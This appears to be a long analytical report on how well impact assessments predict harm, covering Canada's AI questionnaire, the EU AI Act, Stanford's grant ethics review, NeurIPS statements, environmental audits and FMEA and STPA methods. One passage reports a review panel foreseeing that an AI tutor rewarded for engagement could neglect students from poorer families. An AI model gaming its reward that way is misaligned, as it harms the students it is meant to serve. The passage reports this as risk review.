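Under "impact", officials consider how a decision affects people's rights, dignity, health and income, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed. The data questions cover matters such as personal information and security classification. The raw impact score is the sum of the points from all six areas.

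Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation: whom the department has consulted, how it checks its data and protects people's privacy, and how people can challenge a decision. A department takes 15% off its raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, which in practice means 62. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

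A hypothetical system with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, falls in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, where the government requires less. In a real case, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used on the employment insurance workload give a raw score of 30, which is 18% on the current scale, and a mitigation score of 29. The tool was rated Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the public.

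The weighting is odd for a forecast of harm, because the result depends heavily on things other than what happens to people. Although no real system would score so unevenly, one with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions and to the question about the decision, but no points anywhere else, would score 60 out of 169. That is 36%, or Level II, which the guide defines as "moderate impact".

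A more serious problem at the proposal stage is that the less a team knows about its project, the safer the project looks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If 20 of the invented system's 90 points come from data questions that the team can't answer yet, the team will enter 70 points, or 41%, and plan for a Level II system.

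Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and the result guides which safeguards and consultations they plan. They complete it again before the system goes into production, to check that their answers match what they built, and publish this second version as the final result. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The first version is a forecast made at the proposal stage, but the team can correct its early mistakes before publishing the final version, so an auditor who had only the final version would overrate the team's foresight.

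### When other assessments fall due

The European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment later in a project, under a rule reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*. The rule applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use AI in ways the Act classes as high-risk, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how, for how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people risk, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harms occur. They must then send the results to a regulator.

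An assessment that names the groups at risk and the specific harms they face comes close to making a checkable prediction. But the organization using the system often did not build it, and the model is already finished when the assessment takes place. The assessor can still refuse to use the model, or use it differently, but cannot easily change how somebody else trained it.

As of December 2026, nobody has had to write one of these assessments. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force less than a week before that date, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets organizations reuse parts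 of any data protection impact assessment they have already written under EU privacy law. Given these dates, an audit of the EU assessments against outcomes is unlikely to appear before the end of the decade.

Research funders ask about risks earlier, when researchers apply for money. Applicants to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, completed an ethics checklist with each proposal. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how outside experts then screened proposals in line for funding. Applicants had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue, which gave them a small reason not to declare one. Stanford University requires applicants for its AI grants to submit a statement about risks to society. The NeurIPS conference required a similar statement in 2020, but from researchers submitting finished papers.

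| Assessment | When the authors write it | What exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | With the grant application | A proposal |
| Horizon 2020 ethics checklist | With the grant application | A proposal |
| Canada's assessment, first version | Start of design | A proposal or an early design |
| Canada's assessment, final version | Before production | A finished system |
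| EU fundamental rights assessment | Before first use | A finished system |
| NeurIPS impact statement | With the finished paper | Research results |

### Stanford's review of grant proposals

American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research findings, so many AI projects never come before one. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review they set up at Stanford to fill this gap. They tied it to grants from the university's AI institute because researchers need funding, even if they can ignore advice.

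Applicants add a short statement to their proposal about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them. The institute first chooses on merit which proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each chosen proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panellists come from fields including anthropology, medicine and computer science. They meet to discuss the proposals that worry them most, and some of those teams have to reply before the institute releases any money. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

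In early rounds, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers required a plan for dealing with each risk. The requirement was sensible if the aim was better projects, but it also discouraged applicants from giving the likelihood estimates that a later auditor would need.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for replies from all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects, and in the end it supported every one. Panellists raised at least one issue that the applicants had left out on 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that the panel passed without asking for a reply. So even teams whose work caused little concern had usually missed something that a colleague from another department could see.

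Applicants and panellists also tended to notice different problems. Applicants most often mentioned unrepresentative data, in 18 of the 35 statements. Panellists most often mentioned harm to particular groups, raising it for 11 proposals, though only 7 statements had covered it. Only 2 statements and 4 sets of panel comments dealt with errors by the software or its users, which seems low for such a common problem.

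One of the large grants was for AI tutors that would work with students over a long period. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to focus on those most likely to stay and neglect groups with high dropout rates, often students from poorer families. From the written proposal alone, the panel had predicted a form of reward hacking, how it would arise and whom it would harm. The team promised to test the system on diverse groups and consult experts in educational equity. In response to a separate concern about teachers' jobs, it agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room.

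Panellists can also be wrong. One panel asked a team studying sea-level rise how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet did not expose a community to more sea-level change than anyone else, and the panel dropped the point. An issue that only the panel raised is therefore evidence of a gap in the applicants' list, but it may be a false alarm.

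Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant teams, and researchers from 23 of the 35 projects responded. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design, though with so few responses the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 grantees suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of these described significant changes, including an engineer who was thinking of rebuilding a building-sensor project around privacy. Six more expected the review to affect their work later. One grantee said the panel's advice concerned data collection, which was already finished.

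This is fairly good evidence that researchers found the review useful, but weaker evidence that it made their projects safer. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, and they had no measure of how much the grantees cared about ethics beforehand. Some grantees had applied partly because the review existed. Nobody has reported whether the risks raised about those 26 proposals occurred.

Stanford still runs the review. After running it for five years, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its grantmaking (*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, 2024). Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which offers about 25 projects up to $75,000 each, requires a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

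### What researchers wrote for NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad, but set no standard of quality. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". About 10% of papers in effect opted out, with rates ranging from 25% for papers on theory to 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning.

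Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of these words. They also cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects.

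Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and identified their themes. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and misinformation in about 6% each. These figures include benefits as well as harms, and efficiency was nearly always described as a benefit.

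The stated harms varied widely in specificity. One team with a program for planning community health workers' visits warned that employers might use it to replace those workers with automated calls and texts. That prediction identifies who would suffer and how. A team working on software that cleans up noisy images warned that failures could lead to "biases" in other systems, without making clear whether it meant unfair treatment of people or a technical error. Others wrote only that the effects would depend on the application, or that malicious people might misuse the work.

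Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, but this often meant a whole field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. An auditor could do little with most of the statements, because a warning that doesn't specify who will be harmed or when can't be shown to be false.

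The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, bias and energy use in detail, and its list of possible misuses included fraudulent academic essays, more than two years before ChatGPT made these a problem for schools. But emotional dependence on a chatbot did not clearly fit under any of those headings. OpenAI had also already trained the model when it wrote the statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the conference's statements that researchers had probably written them towards the end of their projects. The statements therefore record what researchers noticed about finished work when they already had test results. They would probably not have been more specific at the proposal stage.

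### Audits of environmental predictions

Before building a road or a quarry, developers in many countries have to predict its effects on noise, traffic, water and wildlife. In principle, those predictions can be checked afterwards by measuring the actual effects. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) did this for 28 British projects in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. The projects' environmental statements contained 865 predictions. Only 488 could be checked, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly so.

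About 386 of the original 865 predictions passed, which is 45%. If all 377 unchecked predictions had been right, the figure would have been 88%. The true rate could lie anywhere in between, and it may well be lower than 79%, since a developer who words a prediction vaguely or takes no measurements makes mistakes harder to find.

The gap was even bigger in Ronald Bisset's earlier audit of four large British projects. Bisset could check only 77 of the 791 predictions, and he judged 57 of those probably accurate. That is 74% of the checked predictions, close to the later result, but only 7% of the total.

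*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley's national audit, reports an average accuracy of 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is an average of how close each prediction came to the measured result, and it covers only predictions that were quantified, testable and critical to the project. The audit is often quoted as contradicting the British results, but the British figure measures something different, the share of predictions that passed.

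The two methods can fairly give the same foresight very different scores. In an invented example, a developer predicts that a quarry will put 10 tonnes of dust a year into the air, and the real figure is 25 tonnes. Dividing the smaller number by the larger makes the prediction 40% accurate. If the developer had written "a small increase in dust" instead, an auditor who only had to decide whether the prediction was roughly right might have passed it.

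Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate where the impact turned out more severe than predicted. They averaged 33% accuracy in those cases, compared with 53% where the impact was as severe as predicted or less so. A single average would hide this difference, even though underestimates matter most. Overestimating dust, for example, wastes some money on sprinklers, while underestimating it by the same factor damages neighbours' lungs.

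An American audit found much the same problem with vague wording as the NeurIPS studies did. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987), in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking*, compared 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements with what had happened. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly accurate, and many of the rest were too vague to be proved wrong.

An impact statement can also score highly while getting the most serious impact wrong. Suppose a quarry's statement makes 40 predictions. The 39 about lorries, noise, dust and tree planting all come true, but the quarry also dries up a village's wells after the statement predicted no effect on groundwater. The statement scores 97.5%. If it had left out groundwater, it would have scored 100%, because an audit that starts from the list of predictions doesn't check for impacts that are not on it. Such an audit can measure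 something like precision but not recall.

The environmental study for the Ok Tedi copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea, finished in 1982, assumed that a dam would hold back the mine's waste. In 1984 a landslide wrecked the dam's foundations. The government let the mine operate without a dam, and for decades the mine discharged tens of millions of tonnes of waste a year into the rivers below. An average score for the study's predictions would be useless to the people who fished and farmed there, however accurate the study was on other matters.

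A fair audit has to start with a list of the impacts that occurred at the site, then check whether each was predicted. It should also weight them by severity, or at least report the worst one separately from the average.

### An audit nobody has done for AI

No published study appears to have scored a set of AI impact assessments against the harm that followed. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest, comparing AI incidents with what companies had told their investors. Bernstein and colleagues compared one group's list of risks with another's, and the NeurIPS studies examined only the texts. A funder can't learn from any of these studies how often an AI impact assessment is right.

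Such an audit would first need the original forecast, with its date. In Canada that means the version from the start of design, which departments would have to keep and release alongside the final one. The auditor would also need to know which edition of the questionnaire each department used, since the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists revisions to its wording section by section.

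To be scored fairly, the forecasts would have to name a mechanism. They would also have to state the size of the harm and the period it covers, so that someone could check both against the system's records. Researchers have built software that suggests harms to assessors, but a longer list of vague harms would only give the auditor more entries to discard.

The auditor should choose projects before looking at how they turned out, and include some that their backers abandoned. Someone outside each project's team would then have to find out what happened, using complaints, successful appeals, court cases, error rates for different groups and interviews with the people affected. Incident databases would not be enough, because they rely on the press.

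The auditor would also need a record of design changes and safeguards to distinguish harms that were prevented from false alarms. The auditor should report uncheckable predictions separately, as the British environmental audits did, so that teams gain nothing by making vague predictions.

Sample size would be a problem even if all this were available. If one project in 20 causes serious harm, 40 assessments will include about two such projects, far too few to estimate recall. Several governments or funders would have to pool their records, which would be much easier if they used similar forms.

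Canada's impact levels allow an easier test. A researcher could check whether Level III systems lead to more successful appeals per thousand decisions than Level I systems do. If they don't, the levels might be a poor guide to harm. But the government requires stronger safeguards at higher levels, so the levels might also have identified the riskier systems correctly, and the safeguards may have prevented the extra harm. To tell which explanation is right, the researcher could look at mistakes that human reviewers caught before a decision went out.

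Stanford could collect useful evidence with little extra work. Seed-grant recipients already have to send the institute a final report, and the institute could ask them to include what became of each risk that they or the panel had raised. One year is too short for most harms to appear, though, because few research projects reach the public that quickly. The institute would need to ask again several years later, when some of the researchers will have left and some of the work will be in other people's products.

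### Whether assessed impacts track real harms

Some critics doubt that better scoring would help. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and three colleagues (2021) distinguish the harms people experience from impacts, the stand-ins that assessors, companies and regulators agree to measure so that an institution has something to act on. Other assessments, such as environmental and privacy assessments, also rely on stand-ins. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the choice of stand-in reflects who has power in the process. If the people at risk have no part in it, the measured impacts can diverge from the harms, and an organization can score well while people continue to get hurt.

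The Canadian and Stanford assessments show signs of this drift. Canada's questionnaire gives more points to data than to effects on people, perhaps because officials can look up a file's security classification more easily than they can estimate how a wrong refusal affects a family. One Stanford project aimed to detect stress in people at work, and the applicants themselves saw that an oppressive employer could use it to watch staff. The panel asked for specific safeguards, but the team's reply dealt mostly with protecting the data. After more discussion, the researchers promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in all their papers. This may influence other engineers, but it would do little for a worker whose manager buys a copy without those features.

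Measures of success can also shift away from preventing harm. In the Stanford survey, 73% of respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. That benefits the researchers, but it would benefit everyone else only if the criticism would have been about real harm. A careful assessment can also make the wrong comparison. The equality analysis of England's 2020 exam grades compared groups of pupils, but much of the anger was about individual results.

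The critique is persuasive, but it applies to any forecast that somebody wants to score, because an auditor must decide what counts as harm before counting it. The practical remedy is to let the people at risk help choose the measures, and both AI schemes are weak on this. Canadian departments can earn at most 10 of their 77 mitigation points for consultation. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out community stakeholders was an obvious limitation of their review.

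Defenders of impact assessment reply that accuracy is the wrong test, because assessments are valuable mainly for changing projects. Serge Taylor made the classic argument in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of US environmental impact statements. Agencies had to write these statements, so they hired environmental specialists, who then argued for changes from the inside. Outside groups used the published statements to pressure the agencies. Very little of this depended on whether the statements' predictions were correct.

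The AI tutors fit this account. Nobody knows whether the system would have neglected poorer students, but the team agreed to test for it while the change was still easy to make. One engineer told the interviewers that colleagues had spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use their technology because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. They might never have had that discussion without the review.

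This is a good defence of requiring assessments, but a limited one. A change in design helps people only if the hazard was real and the change reduces it, so the assessment's accuracy still matters. The defence can also become impossible to refute, because its supporters can credit the assessment when no harm follows and call the harm unforeseeable when it does.

If a funder has more proposals than its panel can review, it could test whether review reduces harm by randomly choosing which proposals the panel sees. A year later, independent engineers who did not know which projects had been reviewed could compare the designs to see whether the panel changes projects. After five years, the funder could compare complaints and incidents to see whether those changes protect anyone, though detecting a difference in rare harms would take a large number of projects.

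## Failure-mode and hazard analysis checked against incidents

Most impact assessors start from the people a system might affect, whereas safety engineers start from the system and work out how each part could go wrong. Engineers have listed possible failures this way since the 1940s, first for military equipment, and hospitals took up the practice in the early 1990s. Hospitals also keep records of their incidents, so researchers there have been able to compare the lists with what went wrong, which nobody has done for AI impact assessments.

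### FMEA on an AI proposal

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team breaks a process into steps and lists the ways each step can fail, called failure modes. For each one, the team notes the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice, then scores it from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detectability is scored in reverse, so a 10 means that existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) of up to 1,000 and deals with the highest numbers first.

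In an invented example, a group of family doctors applies for money to build software that sorts patients' messages. A language model will read each message and mark it as urgent or routine. Urgent messages will go to a duty doctor, and routine ones will join a queue that other doctors clear within two days. Requests for repeat prescriptions will go to a separate desk. The model doesn't exist yet, but the proposal describes the steps, so the team can already fill in a table:

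| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive message | The message is lost before the model reads it | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| Rate urgency | An urgent message is rated routine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Rate urgency | A routine message is rated urgent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Send to desk | A prescription request goes to the wrong desk | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

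In the second row, the effect might be that a patient with chest pain waits two days for an answer, and the cause might be that the patient described the pain in unusual words. The team scores severity at 8, based on medical knowledge. It scores occurrence at 3 because it expects the model to handle such messages well, but this is a guess, since nobody has trained the model yet. It scores detectability at 8 because nobody will look at the message until a doctor reaches it in the queue.

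### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The missed emergency and the misdirected prescription request both have an RPN of 192, so the team should give them equal priority. Suppose the team then decides that both are slightly worse than it thought, and raises each severity score by one point. An extra point on one score adds the product of the other two to the RPN. The prescription request's severity goes from 3 to 4, which adds 8 × 8 = 64 and brings its RPN to 256. The missed emergency's severity goes from 8 to 9, which adds only 3 × 8 = 24 and brings its RPN to 216, so the team now has to fix the prescription desk first.

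Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, use the same scores to argue that the RPN calculation is invalid. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. The occurrence scale in their hospital study has uneven steps. A 5 meant once every six months, an 8 meant once a month and a 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 8 makes a failure six times as frequent and raises the RPN by 60%. Moving from 8 to 9 makes it about eight times as frequent again but raises the RPN by only 12.5%.

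The numbers also look more precise than they are. Multiplying three whole-number scores from 1 to 10 gives only 120 different products, so 88% of the values up to 1,000 can never occur. The next value below 1,000 is 900. Meanwhile, 24 combinations of scores multiply to 72, and they can describe very different dangers.

Ranking failures by risk priority number (RPN) can put a very severe one low on the list. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, ranked the possible failures in a British cancer centre's radiotherapy for lung cancer. The highest RPN, 400, went to coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which can enlarge the irradiated area. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, so its RPN was 40, too low for the top ten.

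Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried ranking failures by a three-digit code. They subtracted one from each score and wrote the results side by side, severity first, so treating the wrong patient became 911 and ranked joint third. This code has the opposite fault, because severity overrides the other two scores. A failure scored 10, 1 and 1 becomes 900 and outranks one scored 9, 10 and 10, which becomes 899, even though the second happens all the time and nobody would catch it.

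A team that knew the real frequencies and costs could multiply them, as in the city's decision rule from the drawbridge experiment. But a team rarely knows them at the proposal stage, so it would do better to keep the three scores separate and look at every very severe failure, whatever its combined score.

### Failure lists and hospital records

If bad arithmetic puts failures in the wrong order, a team can correct the order later, but it can't rank a failure it never listed. Unlike the environmental audits, three hospital studies could measure recall (the share of reported incidents that were on the list), because they started from the incidents and looked for each one.

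In 2009, two teams at a London hospital trust carried out separate FMEAs on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that require close patient monitoring. Shebl and colleagues, who ran the study, had invited 70 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff, and 14 took part. Shebl then spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards and concluded that both teams had mapped the main steps correctly.

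The lists of failures were less complete. The trust's database held 22 relevant incident reports from the three years to January 2009, and the teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them, a recall of 59%. Seven of the nine misses were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database, and the other two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. A consultant who later reviewed the lists noticed that they also left out checks for allergies and records of the patient's age and weight.

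One likely reason experienced staff would overlook the most common failure is that people who go through a process step by step tend to picture someone doing each step badly and forget that it may not happen at all.

The teams' scores did not match the records either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The database listed as "rare" the one failure that a team expected every three or four days. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7, but every matching report recorded minor harm or none.

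The teams may still have been right. Staff don't report every incident, and someone who has just seen a patient escape unhurt will probably rate the incident as mild. The teams were imagining how badly an incident could go, which may be a better guide to rare disasters.

The dates are a bigger reason for caution, because the incidents happened before the teams met. The teams could have found the failures they missed by searching their own trust's database. Their 59% measures how well they remembered or worked out failures that had already happened at their trust, which should be easier than forecasting.

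Gilmore and Rowbottom's centre did slightly better. A physicist drafted a list of 34 possible failures, partly from earlier risk assessments. Two oncologists, another physicist and three radiographers then scored them, and the final list had 36. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. Over two years, the centre treated 750 patients with this kind of radiotherapy and recorded 38 relevant incidents. The list covered 25 of them, or 66%.

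Of the 13 incidents it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff skipped a weekly scan, and in one, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable, and it is the only one of the 13 that can plausibly be called unforeseeable.

The team may not have had delays in mind, because it was looking for ways the wrong radiation could be delivered to the wrong place. But late treatment can harm a cancer patient too, so leaving out delays made the list less useful. The recall figure also depends on how broadly the team worded its entries. Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge, for example, that "a planner produces a plan that the machine can't deliver" was a single entry that could have many different causes. None of the 38 incidents was worse than a minor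 radiation error, so the study can't show how well the list covered serious accidents.

The third study is the closest of the three to a test of a forecast, because its list clearly came before the incidents. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, started with 23 failures that a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had already identified in its standard radiotherapy. They added these to a reporting system as buttons. Staff who saw a problem pressed the matching button or, if there was none, opened a new issue. In 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, 133 of them relevant to the analysis.

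| Study | What the team analysed | Relevant incidents | On the list | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 (59%) | Omitted doses |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 (66%) | Delays and scheduling |
| Kornek and colleagues | Standard radiotherapy | 133 | 91 (68%) | Mostly errors in treatment planning |

The 68% makes the German list look better than it was. In 68 reports, the same failure had occurred, with a healthy organ that the beam should avoid either missing from the treatment plan or wrongly labelled or outlined. Without those reports, the list covers only 23 of the remaining 65, or 35%. Staff may also have favoured failures already on the list because pressing a button was easier than describing a new problem.

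Counting types of failure instead of reports gives a similar result. The 91 matching reports involved 11 of the 23 listed failures, and the other 42 reports led the hospital to add 16 new failures to the list. Recall by type is therefore about 41% and precision 48%. Both figures are rough, partly because some of the 12 listed failures that nobody reported may be rare or well guarded against.

Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference between the risk priority numbers (RPNs) of the added failure modes and those of the original 23. The added failure mode with the highest RPN was a clerical slip, in which someone mistypes a patient's details, fails to find the existing file and opens a second one. The planners may then not know how much radiation the patient has already had. Another involved an AI model that the hospital was using for research, which could outline healthy tissue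 as a tumour. The model had also picked out a tumour that doctors had already treated.

Incident reports were less useful for correcting the scores. Kornek and colleagues tested whether the number of reports contradicted the experts' occurrence scores. After 15 months in a department that gave about 940 treatments a week, they had enough evidence to raise one of the 23 scores and could not disprove the rest. A project team guessing how often an untrained model will fail has much less evidence.

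All three lists described processes that were already running, and the people who wrote the lists had seen those processes go wrong. A team with only a proposal has no operating history and should expect to do worse, though nobody has measured by how much. Newcomers might notice problems such as omitted doses because they are not used to them, but that seems unlikely to make up for knowing much less about how the work is really done.

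The doctors who want software to sort messages have no incidents of their own to study. They could partly make up for this by reading incident reports from practices that already use similar software, and complaints about the telephone line it would replace. A receptionist could also tell them which patients play down their symptoms.

### STPA on the same proposal

System-theoretic process analysis is a four-step method in which analysts start from the outcomes they want to avoid and work back to the decisions that could cause them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s because she thought safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so checking each part separately cannot show that the system is safe.

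First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the message-sorting software, one loss is that a patient dies or falls seriously ill because they didn't get prompt care. The hazard is that an urgent message stays unread for longer than is safe.

The second step is to draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The model controls which messages the duty doctor sees. The practice manager controls the model's threshold, which is how sure it must be to mark a message as urgent. The duty doctor tells the manager when too many trivial messages get through. The doctors who clear the routine queue answer the messages in it but don't report back to anyone. People belong in the diagram because many designs rely on someone to catch the software's mistakes, as Uber's did when its test car killed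 a pedestrian in 2018.

In the third step, the analysts take each action in the diagram and consider when it would be unsafe. There are only four possible types of unsafe action, according to Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. Applied to marking a message as urgent, they might give this:

| Type | In the message-sorting system |
|---|---|
| Necessary action missing | The model doesn't mark a message about chest pain |
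| Action wrong or inadequate | It marks so many routine messages that the duty doctor starts to skim them |
| Wrong time or order | It marks a message on Friday evening, after the duty doctor has gone home |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The mark disappears once the doctor opens the message, before anyone has phoned the patient |

In the last step, the analysts look for ways each unsafe action might happen, called loss scenarios. One might begin with the duty doctor complaining about false alarms. The manager raises the threshold, the complaints stop, and the manager concludes that the change worked. But more of the urgent messages now land in the routine queue. The doctors there deal with them two days late and don't tell the manager, because that isn't part of anyone's job. The next time the duty doctor is busy, the manager raises the threshold again.

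The FMEA table already included an urgent message rated as routine, so both methods caught the basic error. But the table had no entry for the rising threshold, because no single step fails in that scenario. The model applies the threshold it was given, and the doctors and the manager do their jobs as the proposal describes. At this stage, the team could easily add a button for messages that should have been urgent, and require the manager to check how often doctors press it before changing the threshold.

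Many of the failures that the hospital teams missed also fit STPA's four types of unsafe action. An omitted dose or a skipped scan is a missing necessary action, and a delay is an action at the wrong time. Nobody seems to have repeated the hospital analyses with STPA, so there is no direct evidence that it would have caught these failures. An FMEA team could work through the same four types for each step in its table.

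STPA analysts don't score likelihood, so they avoid the problems of the RPN. They can trace each scenario back to a loss and start with the worst losses. But a funder reading the result can't tell whether to expect a scenario every week or once a century.

### STPA at Google

Google's engineers first used STPA in 2020, to make the company's services more reliable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot there in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. If they had done the analysis at the outset, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

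If this is right, the pilot was well worth doing. But the judgment was made in retrospect, so it is as open to hindsight bias as the jurors' verdict on the drawbridge. It also assumes that Google would have acted on the warnings. The figure counts only successes, so it can't be used to calculate recall or precision.

Falzone and Sloss describe a similar case from 2021. Google had an automatic tool that reduced a service's allotment of computing resources if the service consistently used less than it had been allotted. The tool received a usage figure for one important service that was much too low, so it calculated a new allotment well below what the service needed. Google's system delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice that a cut was coming. When the cut took effect, it caused a major outage.

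Engineers had concentrated on how the tool calculated new allotments and knew less about where its usage figures came from. In Falzone and Sloss's STPA analysis of the tool, a usage figure that was too low "quickly jumped out" as a danger. The example illustrates the method well and shows why analysts should examine feedback as well as commands. It is weak evidence that STPA can predict failures, because the outage was already known.

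A case from Google Maps is better evidence. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a system that received lists of closed roads from an outside supplier and marked the closures on the map. It compared each new list with the previous one and published only the differences. If it once failed to publish a closure, the road stayed open on the map. The next list also included the closure, so the system found no difference and never tried again.

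Google's engineers used STPA to find a flaw in a system whose components all worked as intended. The analysis took 26 hours, and they fixed the flaw before it caused an incident. Anyone can follow the logic and see that a single failure to publish would have left the map wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend using the method when a team has only a design document, and a team with a proposal is in nearly the same position. We can't tell from this case how many other flaws the engineers overlooked.

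Falzone and Sloss report that engineers at Google have found hundreds of scenarios this way, with a few weeks of work for each analysis. They don't say how many outages the analyses failed to anticipate. Everyone who has published these results works with the method at Google and recommends it, so an independent count would be useful.

STPA may also be less effective on AI. The engineers could find the flaw in the road-closure system because somebody had written down its rules, but nobody writes the rules by which a language model classifies a message as urgent. The proposal can describe the threshold, the queue and the duty doctor's hours, so analysts can study those, but they can't examine how the model classifies messages in the same way.

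### Trials on machine learning

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of both methods. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with them for another ten, so their answers are first impressions.

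The interviewees liked having a clear order of steps, since their own practice was often improvised. They were less sure about general-purpose systems, because FMEA starts with a list of functions, which is hard to write for a language model that people may use for almost anything. Some doubted that they could score likelihood at all. One research scientist said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Interviewees also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it, and the later trials have supplied little.

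Another limit, which Rismani and colleagues point out, is that both methods take the project's purpose for granted. Analyzing software that guesses people's gender from their faces might make it slightly safer, but would not settle whether anyone should build it. A funder therefore has to judge the purpose separately.

Several of the same researchers then applied both methods to AI that generates images from text. For *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), they interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who used them. They analysed how developers prepare training data, how they combine the image model with filters, and how a film-maker might use the result. Each method produced 47 entries across these stages, and each analysis took the lead researcher about 10 to 12 hours per stage.

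The researchers did this without any details of the model. One FMEA entry concerned the filter that removes non-English text from the training data. The filter might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, and the system would then not recognize those words when artists from those groups used them. This is a good forecast by the standard for a hit because it identifies the mechanism and the victims.

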